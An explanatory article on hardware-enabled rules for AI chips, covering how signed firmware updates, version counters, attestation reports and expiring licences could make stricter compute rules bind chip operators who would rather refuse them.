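# Making updates to AI chip rules binding when operators can refuse them

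## What are hardware-based rules for AI chips, and why do they need updating?

Hardware-based rules for AI chips are limits on how a chip can be used, which the chip itself or a component sealed in with it checks or enforces. Such a rule might stop a chip from contributing to a training run above a certain size, or from working outside certain countries. Some of the building blocks are in everyday use, but chips that enforce detailed rules about AI work exist only as proposals and early prototypes. The rules would need to change during the chip's life, and by then the chip is in a data centre controlled by its operator, the company or state that runs it.

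### Why put rules on chips

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor that performs many simple calculations at once. These are mostly multiplications of large grids of numbers, which make up most of the work of training or running an AI model. The best-known examples are the graphics processing units (GPUs) made by the American company Nvidia.

Engineers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), meaning single additions or multiplications. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on the makers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Nvidia's H100 chip peaks at roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second in a number format common in training. At that rate, one H100 would need more than 300 years to reach the EU figure, and ten thousand would need about twelve days. AI developers therefore buy chips by the thousand and wire them together.

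Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, names three properties that make computing power easier to regulate than data, algorithms or finished models. Outsiders can detect a large training run because it needs a building and a lot of electricity, governments can restrict who buys advanced chips, and computing operations can be counted. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, point out that very few companies make the chips, which also makes regulation easier.

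Within one country, a regulator could rely on cloud companies to check compliance. Petrie and Aarne (2025) argue in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that rival states may have nobody they would all trust to look so closely at their AI programmes. A device that checks compliance on the spot and discloses only the result could do the checking instead. It could also block a violation before it happens, whereas fines and sanctions come afterwards.

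### Three example rules

A cap on training computation limits how many operations may go into one model, but each chip performs only a small share of a large run. Petrie and Aarne sketch a way to add up the shares. Every device keeps a log of operation counts, with one entry for each device whose work could have influenced the data it now holds, and attaches this log to any data it sends. The receiving device copies the entries it lacks and, where it already has one, keeps the higher count. Separate entries prevent double counting. Suppose one device performs 2,000 operations and passes the result to another, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back. If the first device simply added the incoming total to its own, it would count 5,000 operations instead of 3,000. For a cluster of a million devices, the log would take up about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the data that accelerators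 already exchange.

A developer might still split one large training run into several small ones by feeding the partly trained model back in as if it were new data. One remedy is to delay the use of unexplained outside data. Petrie and Aarne calculate that with a cap of 10²⁶ operations and a three-month delay, a developer would need ten restarts and at least 30 months to reach 10²⁷ operations.

A location limit works by timing a signal exchanged between the chip and a server at a known place. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within ten milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. In practice, the method usually shows little more than which country a chip is in. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which a chip enters a restricted mode if it cannot confirm that it is in an allowed location.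 The paper also notes that whoever runs the servers could shut down a particular chip by not answering it.

A list of permitted workloads restricts a chip to running only what is on the list. An authority might approve one particular model with its safeguards switched on, or a common scientific simulation. Many chips that only serve finished models to customers could work under such a list. But an approved model may turn out to be more dangerous than anyone knew when it was approved.

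All of these rules apply to the computation, not its purpose. If an operator uses a model to search software for security holes, nothing on the chip shows whether the operator intends to repair or exploit them.

### The flexHEG proposal

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG) is a proposed system that could implement any of these rules and later replace them with others. The concept came from David Dalrymple, a researcher at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, a short memo, set out the idea in August 2024. That month, Dalrymple published the longer interim report with James Petrie, Onni Aarne and Nora Ammann. ARIA then commissioned the three-part study published in April 2025.

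The design has two main parts. One is the guarantee processor, a small general-purpose processor placed between the AI chip and the outside world. It can access the data and instructions going in and out of the chip, and some of what happens inside it. It can encrypt data, sign statements about the work the chip has done, and, if its firmware includes enforcement, block work that breaks a rule. Its designers would publish its full plans so that a suspicious government could look for hidden functions and compare the plans with sample chips.

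A tamper-protected enclosure surrounds both processors. Without it, an operator could cut the guarantee processor out of the circuit or read its secret keys. If sensors detect an attempt to break in, the enclosure wipes those keys, and it can also permanently disable the AI chip by blowing a large number of microscopic fuses. A simpler enclosure would only leave signs of tampering for an inspector to find later. Petrie and Aarne consider that enough if the device only reports on past use, but not if it has to make guarantees about future use.

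Dalrymple's original vision was more ambitious. Each device would be free of software bugs and immune to physical attack, and would apply an internationally agreed ruleset on its own. It would send nothing to any authority, and no authority would need to know who owned it or where it was. The ruleset would also limit future rulesets, so that no later update could, for instance, require devices to report to a government.

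By 2025 Petrie and colleagues, Dalrymple among them, had concluded that early versions could not achieve this:

- Many safety properties of AI models are too vague for a chip to test automatically, and intent leaves no trace in the computation. Some information would therefore have to go to an outside authority.
- Nobody could justify complete trust in the device before it had seen wide use, so inspectors would have to visit now and then, and for that they would need a register of owners and locations.
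- Limits on future updates would require a formal language exact enough to define a term like "backdoor", along with a bottom layer of firmware that nobody could correct afterwards.

They also expected some states to see a binding ruleset as a breach of sovereignty. Their 2025 design keeps automatic enforcement as an option. The other option is for the device only to produce trustworthy statements about its own use, which the operator passes on voluntarily or because a government requires it.

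### Firmware, signatures and version numbers

Firmware is the low-level code that controls a device's basic functions. Its maker can replace the firmware after sale, but not the circuits. The ruleset is the set of rules a device currently applies, and it arrives either as part of the firmware or alongside it. Changing a ruleset might require new code, or only a new number in a settings file, such as a higher cap.

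A signed update is new firmware or a new ruleset with one or more digital signatures, which the device checks before accepting the update. Only the holder of a secret key can produce such a signature. The manufacturer normally holds the key for consumer devices, but the holder for a flexHEG device could be anyone from the chip's owner to a group of states.

Secure boot applies a similar check each time the device starts, and lets it run only firmware that an authorised party has signed. This keeps an operator from running its own version with the rules left out. Old firmware also has a valid signature, so many devices add a version counter, a stored number that sets the oldest version the device will run. The counter can only rise, and once it does, the operator cannot go back to versions below it.

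Attestation is a device's signed report of which firmware and ruleset it is running. The signing key stays inside the device, so a remote regulator or business partner can check that the report came from that device.

### What exists today

Most of these basic functions are ordinary technology. iPhones use secure hardware to keep out unauthorised software, and Google remotely checks the chips in its data centres for signs of compromise, according to *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. AI chips from the leading firms have many of the same features. Ansari adds that the H100 already contains counters for the operations it performs, although Nvidia designed them to find faults and an operator can access them through the firmware.

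Location checks have gone furthest. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that verifies the identity and location of its products. The tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs and also checks their integrity cryptographically, as Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. These functions supply information but do not stop a chip from working in the wrong place. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would make location checks compulsory for advanced chips. In March 2026 the American chip industry's trade association called such requirements "potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, has since said that Nvidia's staff privately told him the company could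 meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026).

A complete flexHEG device is much further off. Enclosures that respond to tampering exist, and Petrie and Aarne counted four products with the top rating under the American standard for such hardware. But these protect small cryptographic processors, which give off far less heat than an accelerator. The 2024 interim report mentioned a proof of concept made from off-the-shelf parts for less than $5,000 a unit, though its builders did not intend it to meet all the security requirements. The memo from that summer expressed hope for convincing prototypes by the end of 2025. In April 2026, Ansari still listed on-chip counting of operations, including flexHEG, among the mechanisms that need research, and cited an estimate that development would take 18 months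 to four years and that chips with the feature would take another four years to become widespread.

### Why the rules would have to change after sale

The first version will contain ordinary security holes, like those researchers regularly find in the protected areas of commercial processors, as well as flaws in the rules themselves. For example, a developer could evade a limit on model size by training several smaller networks separately and sending each question to whichever handles it best. The guarantee processor would treat each network as a complete model within the limit. Petrie and colleagues think regulators could largely make up for this by adjusting the limit, but regulators would need a way to get the new limit onto chips already in use.

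Fixed thresholds also go out of date, and can become either too low or too high. The computation behind the largest training runs has doubled about every six months, by Ansari's account, so a threshold that once singled out a few exceptional models soon covers ordinary ones. One proposal would raise the EU threshold tenfold, to 10²⁶. At that rate of growth, the largest runs would also grow tenfold in about 20 months. But CNAS points out that as chips and algorithms improve, a given dangerous capability takes less hardware to reach, which is a reason to lower a limit. Chips last long enough for both effects to matter. Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate that a generation of accelerators stays useful for frontier work for 2.7 to 3.9 years after its successor appears. In that time, the largest training runs would grow between 40-fold and 220-fold at the same rate.

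The third reason is that evidence and politics change. Researchers may learn that certain ways of building models are much safer than others, or an accident may persuade governments to temporarily halt the largest training runs. States may reach an agreement that nobody anticipated when the chips were made. Rules can also be withdrawn. The United States introduced reporting duties for large training runs by executive order in October 2023 and revoked the order in January 2025. A chip with the 2023 rules fixed in its circuits would have kept applying them. Petrie and colleagues gave this uncertainty as a main reason for making the device programmable.

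A programmable chip can accept new rules, but someone still has to install them. In the simplest arrangement, the responsible parties sign and publish an update, and operators choose whether and when to install it. Because operators physically possess the chips and control what data reaches them, an operator who would be worse off under the new rules can decline to install the update, and the chip will keep running under the old rules.

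## Why can an operator keep the old rules when every update is signed?

A device checks signatures only on the files that someone gives it, so an operator who dislikes a new ruleset can keep the old one by never supplying the new firmware. The operator doesn't need to forge a signature or break into the chip.

### The signature check

Petrie and Aarne set out the check for a flexHEG device in a few lines of pseudocode. The device has a list of *n* authorised signers, each with a public key that can confirm whether a signature came from that signer's secret key. It also has a number *k*, which is how many of them must sign. Someone supplies new firmware with a set of signatures, and the device then works through these steps:

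1. It computes a hash of the firmware, a 256-bit number that comes out completely different if anyone alters even one bit of the file.
2. It goes through the signatures one by one, skipping any from a signer who is not on the list and any from a signer it has already counted.
3. It uses the signer's public key to check each remaining signature against the hash, and counts the signer if the signature is valid.
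4. It accepts the update as soon as the count reaches *k*. If the signatures run out first, it rejects the update.

Suppose five states hold signing keys and an update needs signatures from any three of them. A file arrives with two signatures from state A, one each from B and C, and one from a company that is not on the list. The device counts A once and ignores the company, which leaves three states, so it accepts the file. If it counted duplicates, A could sign three times and approve the update alone.

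The number of signatures required, *k*, can differ by type of update. Petrie and Aarne suggest that a new version of the whole system might need a supermajority, while a change to one setting within an agreed range might need fewer signatures. An update can also replace the list of signers or change *k* for later updates. Requiring several signatures keeps any one party from imposing harsh rules alone, but it leaves open the political question of who should hold the keys.

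The signers decide which firmware may run on the chip, but nothing in the procedure requires anyone to supply the chip with an update. Even if all five signers approve an update, it has no effect on a chip that never receives it. Secure boot does not prevent this, because an ordinary signature does not expire, so firmware that passed the check three years ago still passes today.

### The version counter

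*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes a design that would add usage licences to existing chips through a firmware update. The design relies on a version counter, without which an owner could escape the licences by reloading older firmware. Nvidia's product brief for the H100 lists this kind of rollback protection, so chips already on the market appear to have it.

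CHIPS Alliance's *Security Version Number (SVN) Anti-Rollback Specification* describes a counter in Caliptra, an open-source security component for data-centre chips. The counter is a row of microscopic fuses, and each increase burns at least one more. Nobody can restore a burned fuse, so the number cannot fall. When the chip starts, code in permanent memory compares the firmware's version with the counter and rejects the firmware if its version is lower.

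The version a device is running and the oldest version it will accept are separate numbers. In the specification's example, a device runs version 10 but has a minimum of 7, so it can still go back to 7, 8 or 9. Operators have good reason to want this gap, because a new release may crash machines or slow them down, and raising the minimum is permanent. On AMD's server processors, a separate command, SNP_COMMIT, blocks any return to earlier firmware, according to Linux kernel documentation's *The Definitive SEV Guest API Documentation*. The software that manages the server issues this command.

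The parties who sign an update cannot raise the counter by publishing it. On a Caliptra chip, only newer signed firmware that is already on the device and has passed the start-up check can trigger the burning of a fuse. This protects owners, since malicious software cannot raise the counter and lock them out. But it also means someone must install the new version first. A manufacturer can raise the counter in the factory before selling a chip. For chips already sold, Petrie proposes asking the owners to raise it when they install the new firmware.

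Counters can also run out. A counter with 32 usable steps would last eight years if every quarterly update raised it by one. After that, the device would still reject versions below the last minimum, but the minimum could not be raised to block any later version.

### A worked example

Suppose a chip's counter is at 5 and it runs version 5, which allows training runs of up to 10²⁶ operations. The authorised parties then sign and publish version 6, which lowers the cap to 10²⁵.

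| Stage | Version running | Counter | Versions the chip will accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the operator installs version 6 | 5 | 5 | 5 or 6 |
| After installation, before the counter rises | 6 | 5 | 5 or 6 |
| After the counter rises | 6 | 6 | 6 only |

At every stage the chip rejects version 4 and anything without enough signatures. Before the parties signed version 6, the chip would accept only version 5. Once they signed it, the chip would accept either version. It stops accepting version 5 only when the counter rises, which happens only after the operator has installed version 6.

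In the middle stage, an operator could install version 6, obtain a signed report that the chip is running it, and then reload version 5. Petrie therefore wants regulators to confirm that the counter has risen, preferably from a value included in the chip's report.

An operator who never installs version 6 stays at the first stage indefinitely, and new releases only lengthen the list of versions the chip will accept. Petrie points out that this makes a single bad release dangerous. Suppose version 6 has a bug that lets users switch off the cap, and version 7 repairs it. A chip with its counter at 7 is safe from the bug, but one with its counter at 5 will accept version 5, 6 or 7, so its operator can install the faulty version on purpose and keep it. Operators who put off updates therefore have more versions to choose from than those who install them promptly. Petrie's remedies are to test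 each release thoroughly and, if a flaw still turns up, to instruct owners to install the repair and raise the counter, though this second remedy again depends on the owners' cooperation.

### The freeze attack

In *A Look In the Mirror*, Cappos, Samuel and colleagues (2008) studied a similar problem in ten package managers, the programs that fetch and install software on Linux and similar systems. Package managers often download from mirrors, which are copies of the official software collection run by outside organisations. The researchers applied under false credentials to run official mirrors for five software distributions, and all five accepted.

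A malicious mirror cannot forge signatures, but it can supply old files that have valid ones. In a replay attack, it supplies files older than those the computer has already seen. In a freeze attack, it keeps supplying the same files, so the computer never receives newer ones. The attacker can then exploit a security hole that the missing update would have closed. All ten package managers were vulnerable to freeze attacks. One of them, Stork, checked that the dates on its files never went backwards. This prevented replay attacks but not freeze attacks, in which the dates stay the same. A version counter has the same limitation, since it can stop a chip from returning to an older version but not from staying on its current one.

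As a remedy, Cappos and colleagues proposed putting an expiry date in the metadata, a small signed file that describes what is available. Computers would reject the file after that date. The file is small enough to sign again every day or so, which would be much harder to do for thousands of separate packages.

*Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems* (Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues, 2010) applies this idea in The Update Framework, a set of rules and tools that other update programs can adopt. An automated process frequently signs a short-lived file that identifies the latest release. Under the framework's current specification, a computer that receives an expired file must stop the update and report a possible freeze attack.

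Expiry dates help a computer detect that someone is withholding an update. Without them, a computer that receives nothing new cannot tell whether an update exists. When files expire, an honest server has to send a fresh one even if the software has not changed, so a missing file indicates a problem. If each file lasts a day, an attacker can hide an update for at most about a day before the computer detects a problem. The Update Framework's *Security*, a summary of the design, states that trust "should expire if it is not renewed". Expiry does not force the update through, and the specification acknowledges that an attacker who controls the connection can always block it.

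In this literature, the device's owner is the victim. Samuel and colleagues count an attack as successful if it leaves outdated software in place, and they assume the attacker wants to keep the update program from noticing. An owner who receives a warning can look for another mirror. But when the update is a stricter ruleset for an AI chip, the owner is the operator, who wants the delay. Warning the operator that the rules are out of date would provide no new information, because the operator caused the delay.

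The Update Framework also relies on the surrounding software, which the owner controls, to install updates and handle errors. An expired file interrupts the update process, but the software already on the computer keeps running. An expiry date would bind an unwilling operator only if it stopped or restricted the AI chip itself and the operator could not set back the clock. Expiring licences and rulesets both take this approach.

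### Sending the update remotely

In data centres, the operator normally installs updates to AI chips, whereas many consumer devices download and install updates on their own. Nvidia's *Firmware Update Steps*, for systems with its B200 chips, tells the administrator to run an update command with the user name and password of the server's management controller, wait for a background copy to finish, and then switch the power off and on.

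Security guidance supports this arrangement. *Secure Firmware Update*, from the American non-profit research organisation MITRE, recommends that only authorised administrators be able to start a manual update, because an attacker who could start one at any time could use updates to knock a device out of service. It also treats protection against old firmware as optional. Ordinary security practice aims to protect the owner from outsiders, partly by letting the owner control when updates happen.

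A manufacturer could still design a chip that automatically installs any properly signed update it receives. The operator could then keep the old rules just by stopping the update from arriving. Operators run the network around their own chips, so, like the attacker in a freeze attack, they can block the manufacturer's server while letting all other traffic through.

Operators can also cut the connection entirely, and some have legitimate reasons to do so. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), a paper on governing AI through hardware, notes that not all AI systems stay connected to a network. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the third part of the ARIA study, describes government and military data centres with no outside connection that would release only brief, verifiable statements of compliance. An outsider would struggle to tell whether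 an operator had isolated a site to protect secrets or to avoid updates.

Isolated chips can still be updated. As Petrie and Aarne note, updates can travel by any channel, so staff could carry one into the building on a storage drive. But those staff work for the operator, and an operator who opposes the new rules will not have them do it.

The problem is worse with smuggled chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* argues that chips with built-in enforcement would still block forbidden work after smugglers had taken them out of the authorities' reach. But a smuggled chip would enforce only the rules it had when it disappeared. If governments later agreed on stricter rules, the new owner would have no reason to install them.

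### When voluntary updates are enough

Operators will install many updates willingly. A security fix protects their models from theft, and a higher cap lets them do more. But even an operator who would accept a lower cap if competitors did too has a reason to wait for them to install it first. If every operator waits, the old cap stays in force everywhere.

Petrie and Aarne conclude that voluntary updates are enough if a flexHEG device only has to provide attestation, because its signed report identifies the rules it is applying. In the example, a chip still on version 5 would report version 5. A regulator expecting version 6 would see the difference, but any penalty would have to come from outside the chip.

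They conclude that voluntary updates can't guarantee compliance, because operators could choose not to install the new rules. A chip on version 5 reliably enforces version 5's rules, but its operator could use it in a training run of 5 × 10²⁵ operations, which is half the old cap and five times the new one, without tampering with the chip or forging a signature.

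## When is it enough for a chip to report which rules it runs?

A report of the installed rules is enough if its recipients know which chips should be reporting and can respond before the operator gains much from keeping the old rules. Their response matters because the report does not change what the chip will do. Cloud customers already rely on similar reports to avoid servers with outdated firmware, and they can simply send their data elsewhere. A regulator or a rival state needs some other response, and also has to worry about chips that send no report.

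### How attestation works

Attestation takes place between a device and a verifier, meaning anyone who wants to know what the device is running. For an AI chip, the verifier could be a regulator, a customer or another state. A typical exchange has five steps:

1. The verifier sends a challenge, which is a long random number that it has never used before.
2. Protected hardware on the device measures the firmware by computing its hash. It does this before the firmware starts, so that altered firmware cannot supply a false value.
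3. The device puts the challenge, the hash, the version number and ideally the value of the version counter into a report. It signs the report with its secret key.
4. The verifier checks the signature and confirms that the report contains the right challenge. A certificate from the manufacturer links the signing key to a genuine device.
5. The verifier looks up the hash in a list of official releases, and compares the version with the oldest one that its policy allows.

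Without the challenge, an operator could save a report from a day when the chip was up to date and send copies of it for years. Even with it, an operator with one updated chip could forward every challenge to that chip and do the real work on others. Sharemind's *Intel SGX® Remote Attestation* describes Intel's defence against this, in which the signed report also covers the key material for setting up an encrypted connection. A customer who uses that connection can therefore be confident that the data will reach the environment that produced the report. A regulator checking a whole data centre would instead need a list of the chips and their keys, and would have to challenge each chip separately.

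If an operator refuses version 6, the chip truthfully reports that it is running version 5, and the report fails only the last check, which compares version numbers. To falsify the report, the operator would have to extract the signing key or interfere with the measurement. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, identify protecting this key as the main security problem for chips that report their location. Someone who stole the key could also misreport the firmware version.

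The verifier can change its policy without the operator's help. A regulator could raise the minimum acceptable version from 5 to 6 overnight, and every chip still on version 5 would fail its next check, though the chip would keep working.

### How Intel, AMD and Nvidia treat outdated firmware

Intel and AMD sell server processors with protected areas, called trusted execution environments, that hide a customer's program and data even from the cloud company running the server. Before sending anything secret, the customer can ask for an attestation report. Here the customer is the verifier, and the cloud company is the operator that may not have installed the latest updates.

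Intel calls the hardware, firmware and software that this protection depends on the trusted computing base (TCB). When a security hole requires changes to the TCB, Intel begins a "TCB recovery", in which it releases a repair and new reference data that verifiers use to judge reports. Some repairs can load while the server is running, but others need a restart and new start-up firmware from the computer's maker. A server with the latest repairs gets the status "UpToDate", and one without them gets "OutOfDate". Other statuses cover servers that have the right firmware but unsafe settings.

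The change of status can take a year to reach verifiers. According to Intel's *Platform Security Guidance*, the reference data for the recovery of 10 February 2026 was available that day to verifiers that request the "early" version. Verifiers that request the "standard" version, or specify nothing, will not receive it until 10 February 2027. In December 2026 the standard data still dates from August 2025, so a server without the February repair can pass as up to date.

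Verifiers can also set their own limits. Intel's *Platform TCB* gives sample policies for Trust Authority, an Intel attestation service that applies new reference data as soon as it is released. One policy rejects any server whose firmware level is dated before a chosen day. Another accepts an outdated server until seven months after the date of its level. Under that policy, a server at the level of 12 August 2025 would have been accepted until 12 March 2026, about a month after the February recovery.

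These delays exist because cloud companies need time to update thousands of machines. If the status changed immediately, Intel warns, a verifier could deny service to a large percentage of its users. An outdated status also doesn't prove that an operator has refused an update. Intel's support article *Encountered Error* deals with a machine that still failed attestation after its owner followed the recovery procedure. The remedy included newer start-up firmware from the computer's maker. Intel also planned to begin enforcing a set of updates through its production attestation service on 19 July 2022, but postponed this after problems with the updates on some products. A regulator of AI chips would likewise have to distinguish operators who refuse to update from those who can't.

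When a processor's servicing period ends, Intel stops looking for security holes in it. From the next recovery onwards, Intel no longer gives it a positive attestation result, although the processor still works.

AMD's current system, SEV-SNP, builds the firmware version into the signing key. Earlier AMD systems relied on a version number that the processor's security firmware reported about itself, according to enclaive, a company that sells confidential-computing software. In SEV-SNP, the chip derives the signing key from a secret fused into its circuits and the version numbers of its firmware components. Enclaive explains that the chip can compute the key for its current version or any earlier one, but not for a later one. AMD's online service supplies certificates for these keys, and each certificate covers one physical processor with one set of firmware, according to the internet-standards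 body IETF.

Suppose an AMD processor running version 5 reported that it was running version 6. The verifier would fetch the certificate for that processor at version 6, and the report's signature would not match it. The processor can still produce valid version 5 reports, and the customer decides whether to accept them.

Nvidia has extended attestation to its AI chips under the name "confidential computing". Petrie and Aarne described an early version in April 2025. The server's main processor and GPU contain security keys that can sign a record of the software loaded on them. Two companies, EQTY Lab and Mithril Security, were using such records to document how a developer had trained a model. Nvidia also supported checks at isolated sites, where the verifier can look up device keys in a stored table instead of contacting an online service. The early-access version then covered only single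 servers, and Nvidia did not claim it would withstand sophisticated physical tampering.

The signed record makes it harder for a developer to lie about which software ran, but the developer can still run different software on the same GPUs and produce no record. The Intel and AMD systems have the same limit, because a server with old firmware keeps working and its operator loses only the customers who reject its reports.

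### Chips that do not report

If a chip does not answer a challenge, it may be broken, switched off, stolen or running under the old rules in another building. A verifier can treat a missing answer as a failure, but must first know that the chip exists and who is responsible for it. A register of owners would supply this information. Under the scheme in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, inspectors would carry out random checks that registered owners still control their chips.

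Some chips really will go missing. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox*, American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. Other chips will break down. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, the run was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, and Meta attributed 78% of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed hardware problems. Many such faults may be repairable, but the operator of a large cluster can plausibly report failed chips on a regular basis. A state could therefore declare some working chips lost, with the real losses as cover, and move them to a secret data centre.

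How much this matters depends on how many chips the operator hides. A thousand H100s at peak speed would need about 116 days to perform 10²⁵ operations, so an operator with 100,000 chips would have to hide 1% of them to exceed a cap of 10²⁵ operations within about four months. With only 100 hidden chips, the same run would take more than three years.

Scher and Thiergart apply similar reasoning to whole data centres. The operator accounts for as much of its chips' working time as it can, then argues that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run. They warn that this becomes harder as developers learn to spread one run over many small sites, because a verifier must then add up the unexplained hours at all of them.

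Several measures could reduce unexplained chip losses. Operators could be required to send failed chips to a trusted facility for destruction. Tamper-resistant cameras could monitor the machines without revealing what they compute. Chips could also log when they were switched on and off, so inspectors could ask about any gaps.

### Switching back after reporting

A report shows only which rules the device was running when it signed the report. Until the version counter rises, an operator can go back to version 5 after reporting, although frequent, unannounced challenges would make this riskier.

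A verifier could also ask a developer releasing a model for a signed record of the completed training run, including the ruleset the chips applied. Outsiders could then try to match every published model to a recorded run. A model trained on chips secretly returned to version 5 would have no valid record under version 6.

This method cannot reveal a model that nobody outside the developer sees. According to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, such models become less likely as training costs rise, because companies would hesitate to spend so much on something they could not release. This reasoning applies less to a state, or to a company that can profit from using the model internally.

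### The advantage of updating last

Blocking the return to old firmware gives states an incentive to delay updating. A state could quietly put off the update until the others had installed it. The others couldn't go back, so for a while the late state would be the only one able to break the new rule.

Suppose states A and B each have 100,000 H100s and agree to lower the cap on a training run from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ operations. On the agreed day, A installs version 6 and raises its counters, but B does nothing. B's chips could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about twelve days at peak speed, or in about a month at 40% of peak. A's chips would block any run above 10²⁵ operations. B has not tampered with anything, and its chips correctly report version 5 throughout.

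A can see from B's reports that B is delaying, but A cannot undo its own update. A's chips now reject version 5, so A would need a new release, say version 7, that restored the old cap. If every party to the agreement has to sign new releases, B could block version 7 by refusing to sign.

The two states could limit this advantage by updating in alternate batches. A would update 10,000 chips, B would check the reports and update 10,000 of its own, and they would continue until both had finished. If B stopped partway, A would have at most 10,000 more restricted chips than B, and could keep its remaining chips on version 5. But a state with a secret stock of chips on version 5 would still have an advantage after the last batch.

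### What gives a report force

Reports can have some effect even without a threat of punishment. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that organisations may break rules because they suspect that their competitors are doing so. If an operator is only waiting for its rivals to install a lower cap, reliable evidence that they have done so may therefore be enough to make it update. Operators who want to keep the old cap whatever their rivals do need a stronger reason.

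Inspections help establish whether reports are true and whether any chips are missing. Suppose inspectors examine each chip with probability *p*, and an operator has tampered with *n* chips. The chance that they examine at least one tampered chip is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* uses this formula for sample tests of new devices, but it also applies to inspections of data centres. If inspectors examine one chip in a hundred, they have an 87% chance of picking at least one of 200 tampered chips, but only an 18% chance if there are 20. They must also recognise the tampering.

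Random inspections are better at catching violations that need many chips, such as a large training run, than violations that need only a few. Copying a powerful model out of the protected system might take only one compromised chip. But inspections need no new chips. Scher and Thiergart think physical access can often substitute for technical methods that are not yet ready, if governments are willing to let inspectors in.

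Customers can refuse to use an operator whose chips fail attestation, and suppliers can refuse to sell it more chips. In the Intel and AMD systems, customers have their own reasons to check. A hospital renting a server, for example, wants the latest security fixes to protect its patients' records. An AI company's customers have less reason to care whether its chips apply the newest cap on training, and may prefer the larger model that the old cap allows. A government would probably have to require such checks or put pressure on operators itself.

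Pressure of this kind has little effect on people who obtained their chips illegally, because they were not expecting any legal shipments. More generally, the people most likely to use AI maliciously are the least likely to respond to sanctions.

If an agreement between states relies on reports, the other states can respond to a violation by ceasing to comply themselves. This threat deters violations only if they can respond before the violator gains a decisive lead. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* argues that if reports arrive almost continuously, the violator might have only hours before the others respond. In 2025, the paper judged a decisive gain in that time implausible.

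Under an agreement based on reports, all the states would still have chips capable of the forbidden work. They could therefore respond quickly if one of them broke the agreement, but a breakdown could also set off a sudden race. The paper's game-theoretic model nonetheless suggests that such agreements may often be more stable than those based on enforced rules.

**Access to models.** Updated chips could refuse to share advanced models with outdated chips. The same paper suggests having chips used in AI research share a model only with devices that can prove they are running a recent enough version.

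Petrie and Aarne describe an encryption procedure that could serve this purpose. Before sending data, a device creates a random session key and encrypts it with the public keys of the approved recipients, so only they can read the data. If approval required version 6, a chip on version 5 could not read a model sent this way, even if its operator intercepted it. Operators who refused the update would lose access to new models without any official having to decide on a punishment.

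The pressure would be greatest on operators who depend on models from others. An operator who trains its own models on version 5 chips, or already has an unencrypted copy of the model it wants, loses nothing. The updated chips that send models must enforce the restriction, or their operators could send the model to anyone, but the outdated chips only need to report which rules they run.

### Attestation and compliance guarantees compared

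An attestation report is evidence about a device at one moment, or about work it has already done. A compliance guarantee also covers future use. It must hold even if the operator later decides to break the rules, and it must cover any new rules.

| | Attestation | Compliance guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| What it proves | Which firmware and ruleset the device is running, or which rules it applied to a recorded piece of work | That nobody can use the device in breach of the current rules |
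| Period covered | The moment of the report, or the duration of the recorded work | The present and the future, including after a change of rules |
| If the operator refuses an update | The report shows the old version, and the chip keeps working under the old rules | The chip must stop or restrict its work |
| If the operator stops reporting | Outsiders must find out why and decide how to respond | The chip continues to apply its limits |
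| What the hardware needs | A trustworthy measurement of the firmware, a protected signing key, protection against a return to old versions, and an enclosure that shows signs of tampering | All of these, plus control over the chip's work, a way to make old permissions or rules expire, and an enclosure that disables the chip when someone breaks in |

The difference in enclosures reflects two kinds of adversary. Petrie and Aarne use the term "covert adversary" for someone who will cheat only if they expect to escape detection. Their example is Volkswagen, where dozens of employees were involved in technical changes that let cars wrongly pass emissions tests. A company under domestic regulation usually fits this description, since inspectors can visit and employees can report it. Visible signs of tampering may be enough to deter such a company, especially if it would have to open many chips.

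An overt adversary, such as a state that openly abandons an agreement, does not mind being caught. It has no need to forge reports because it can stop answering challenges and keep using its chips. Signs of tampering would not deter it either, so any remaining restraint would have to come from limits that the chips themselves enforce.

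## How can expiring licences make an operator update?

Expiring licences can make an operator update a chip's firmware if the chip stops working without a current licence and each new licence works only with recent enough firmware. These operating licences are small signed files, different from the export licences governments grant to chip sellers. An operator who refuses an update can keep using the chip until the licences already in hand run out, but must then either install the update or leave the chip idle.

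Suppose again that a chip runs version 5, which caps training runs at 10²⁶ operations, and that version 6 lowers the cap to 10²⁵. The chip has a 90-day licence with a minimum version of 5. When the authorised parties publish version 6, the licence issuer starts putting a minimum version of 6 in every new licence. If the operator refuses to update, events take this course:

1. The chip keeps working under version 5, because its current licence allows that version.
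2. The operator receives a new licence but doesn't load it, since it would not work with version 5.
3. The old licence runs out and the chip stops.
4. The operator loads the new licence. The chip compares the minimum version, 6, with its own version, 5, and stays locked.
5. The operator installs version 6, and the chip starts working again under the lower cap.

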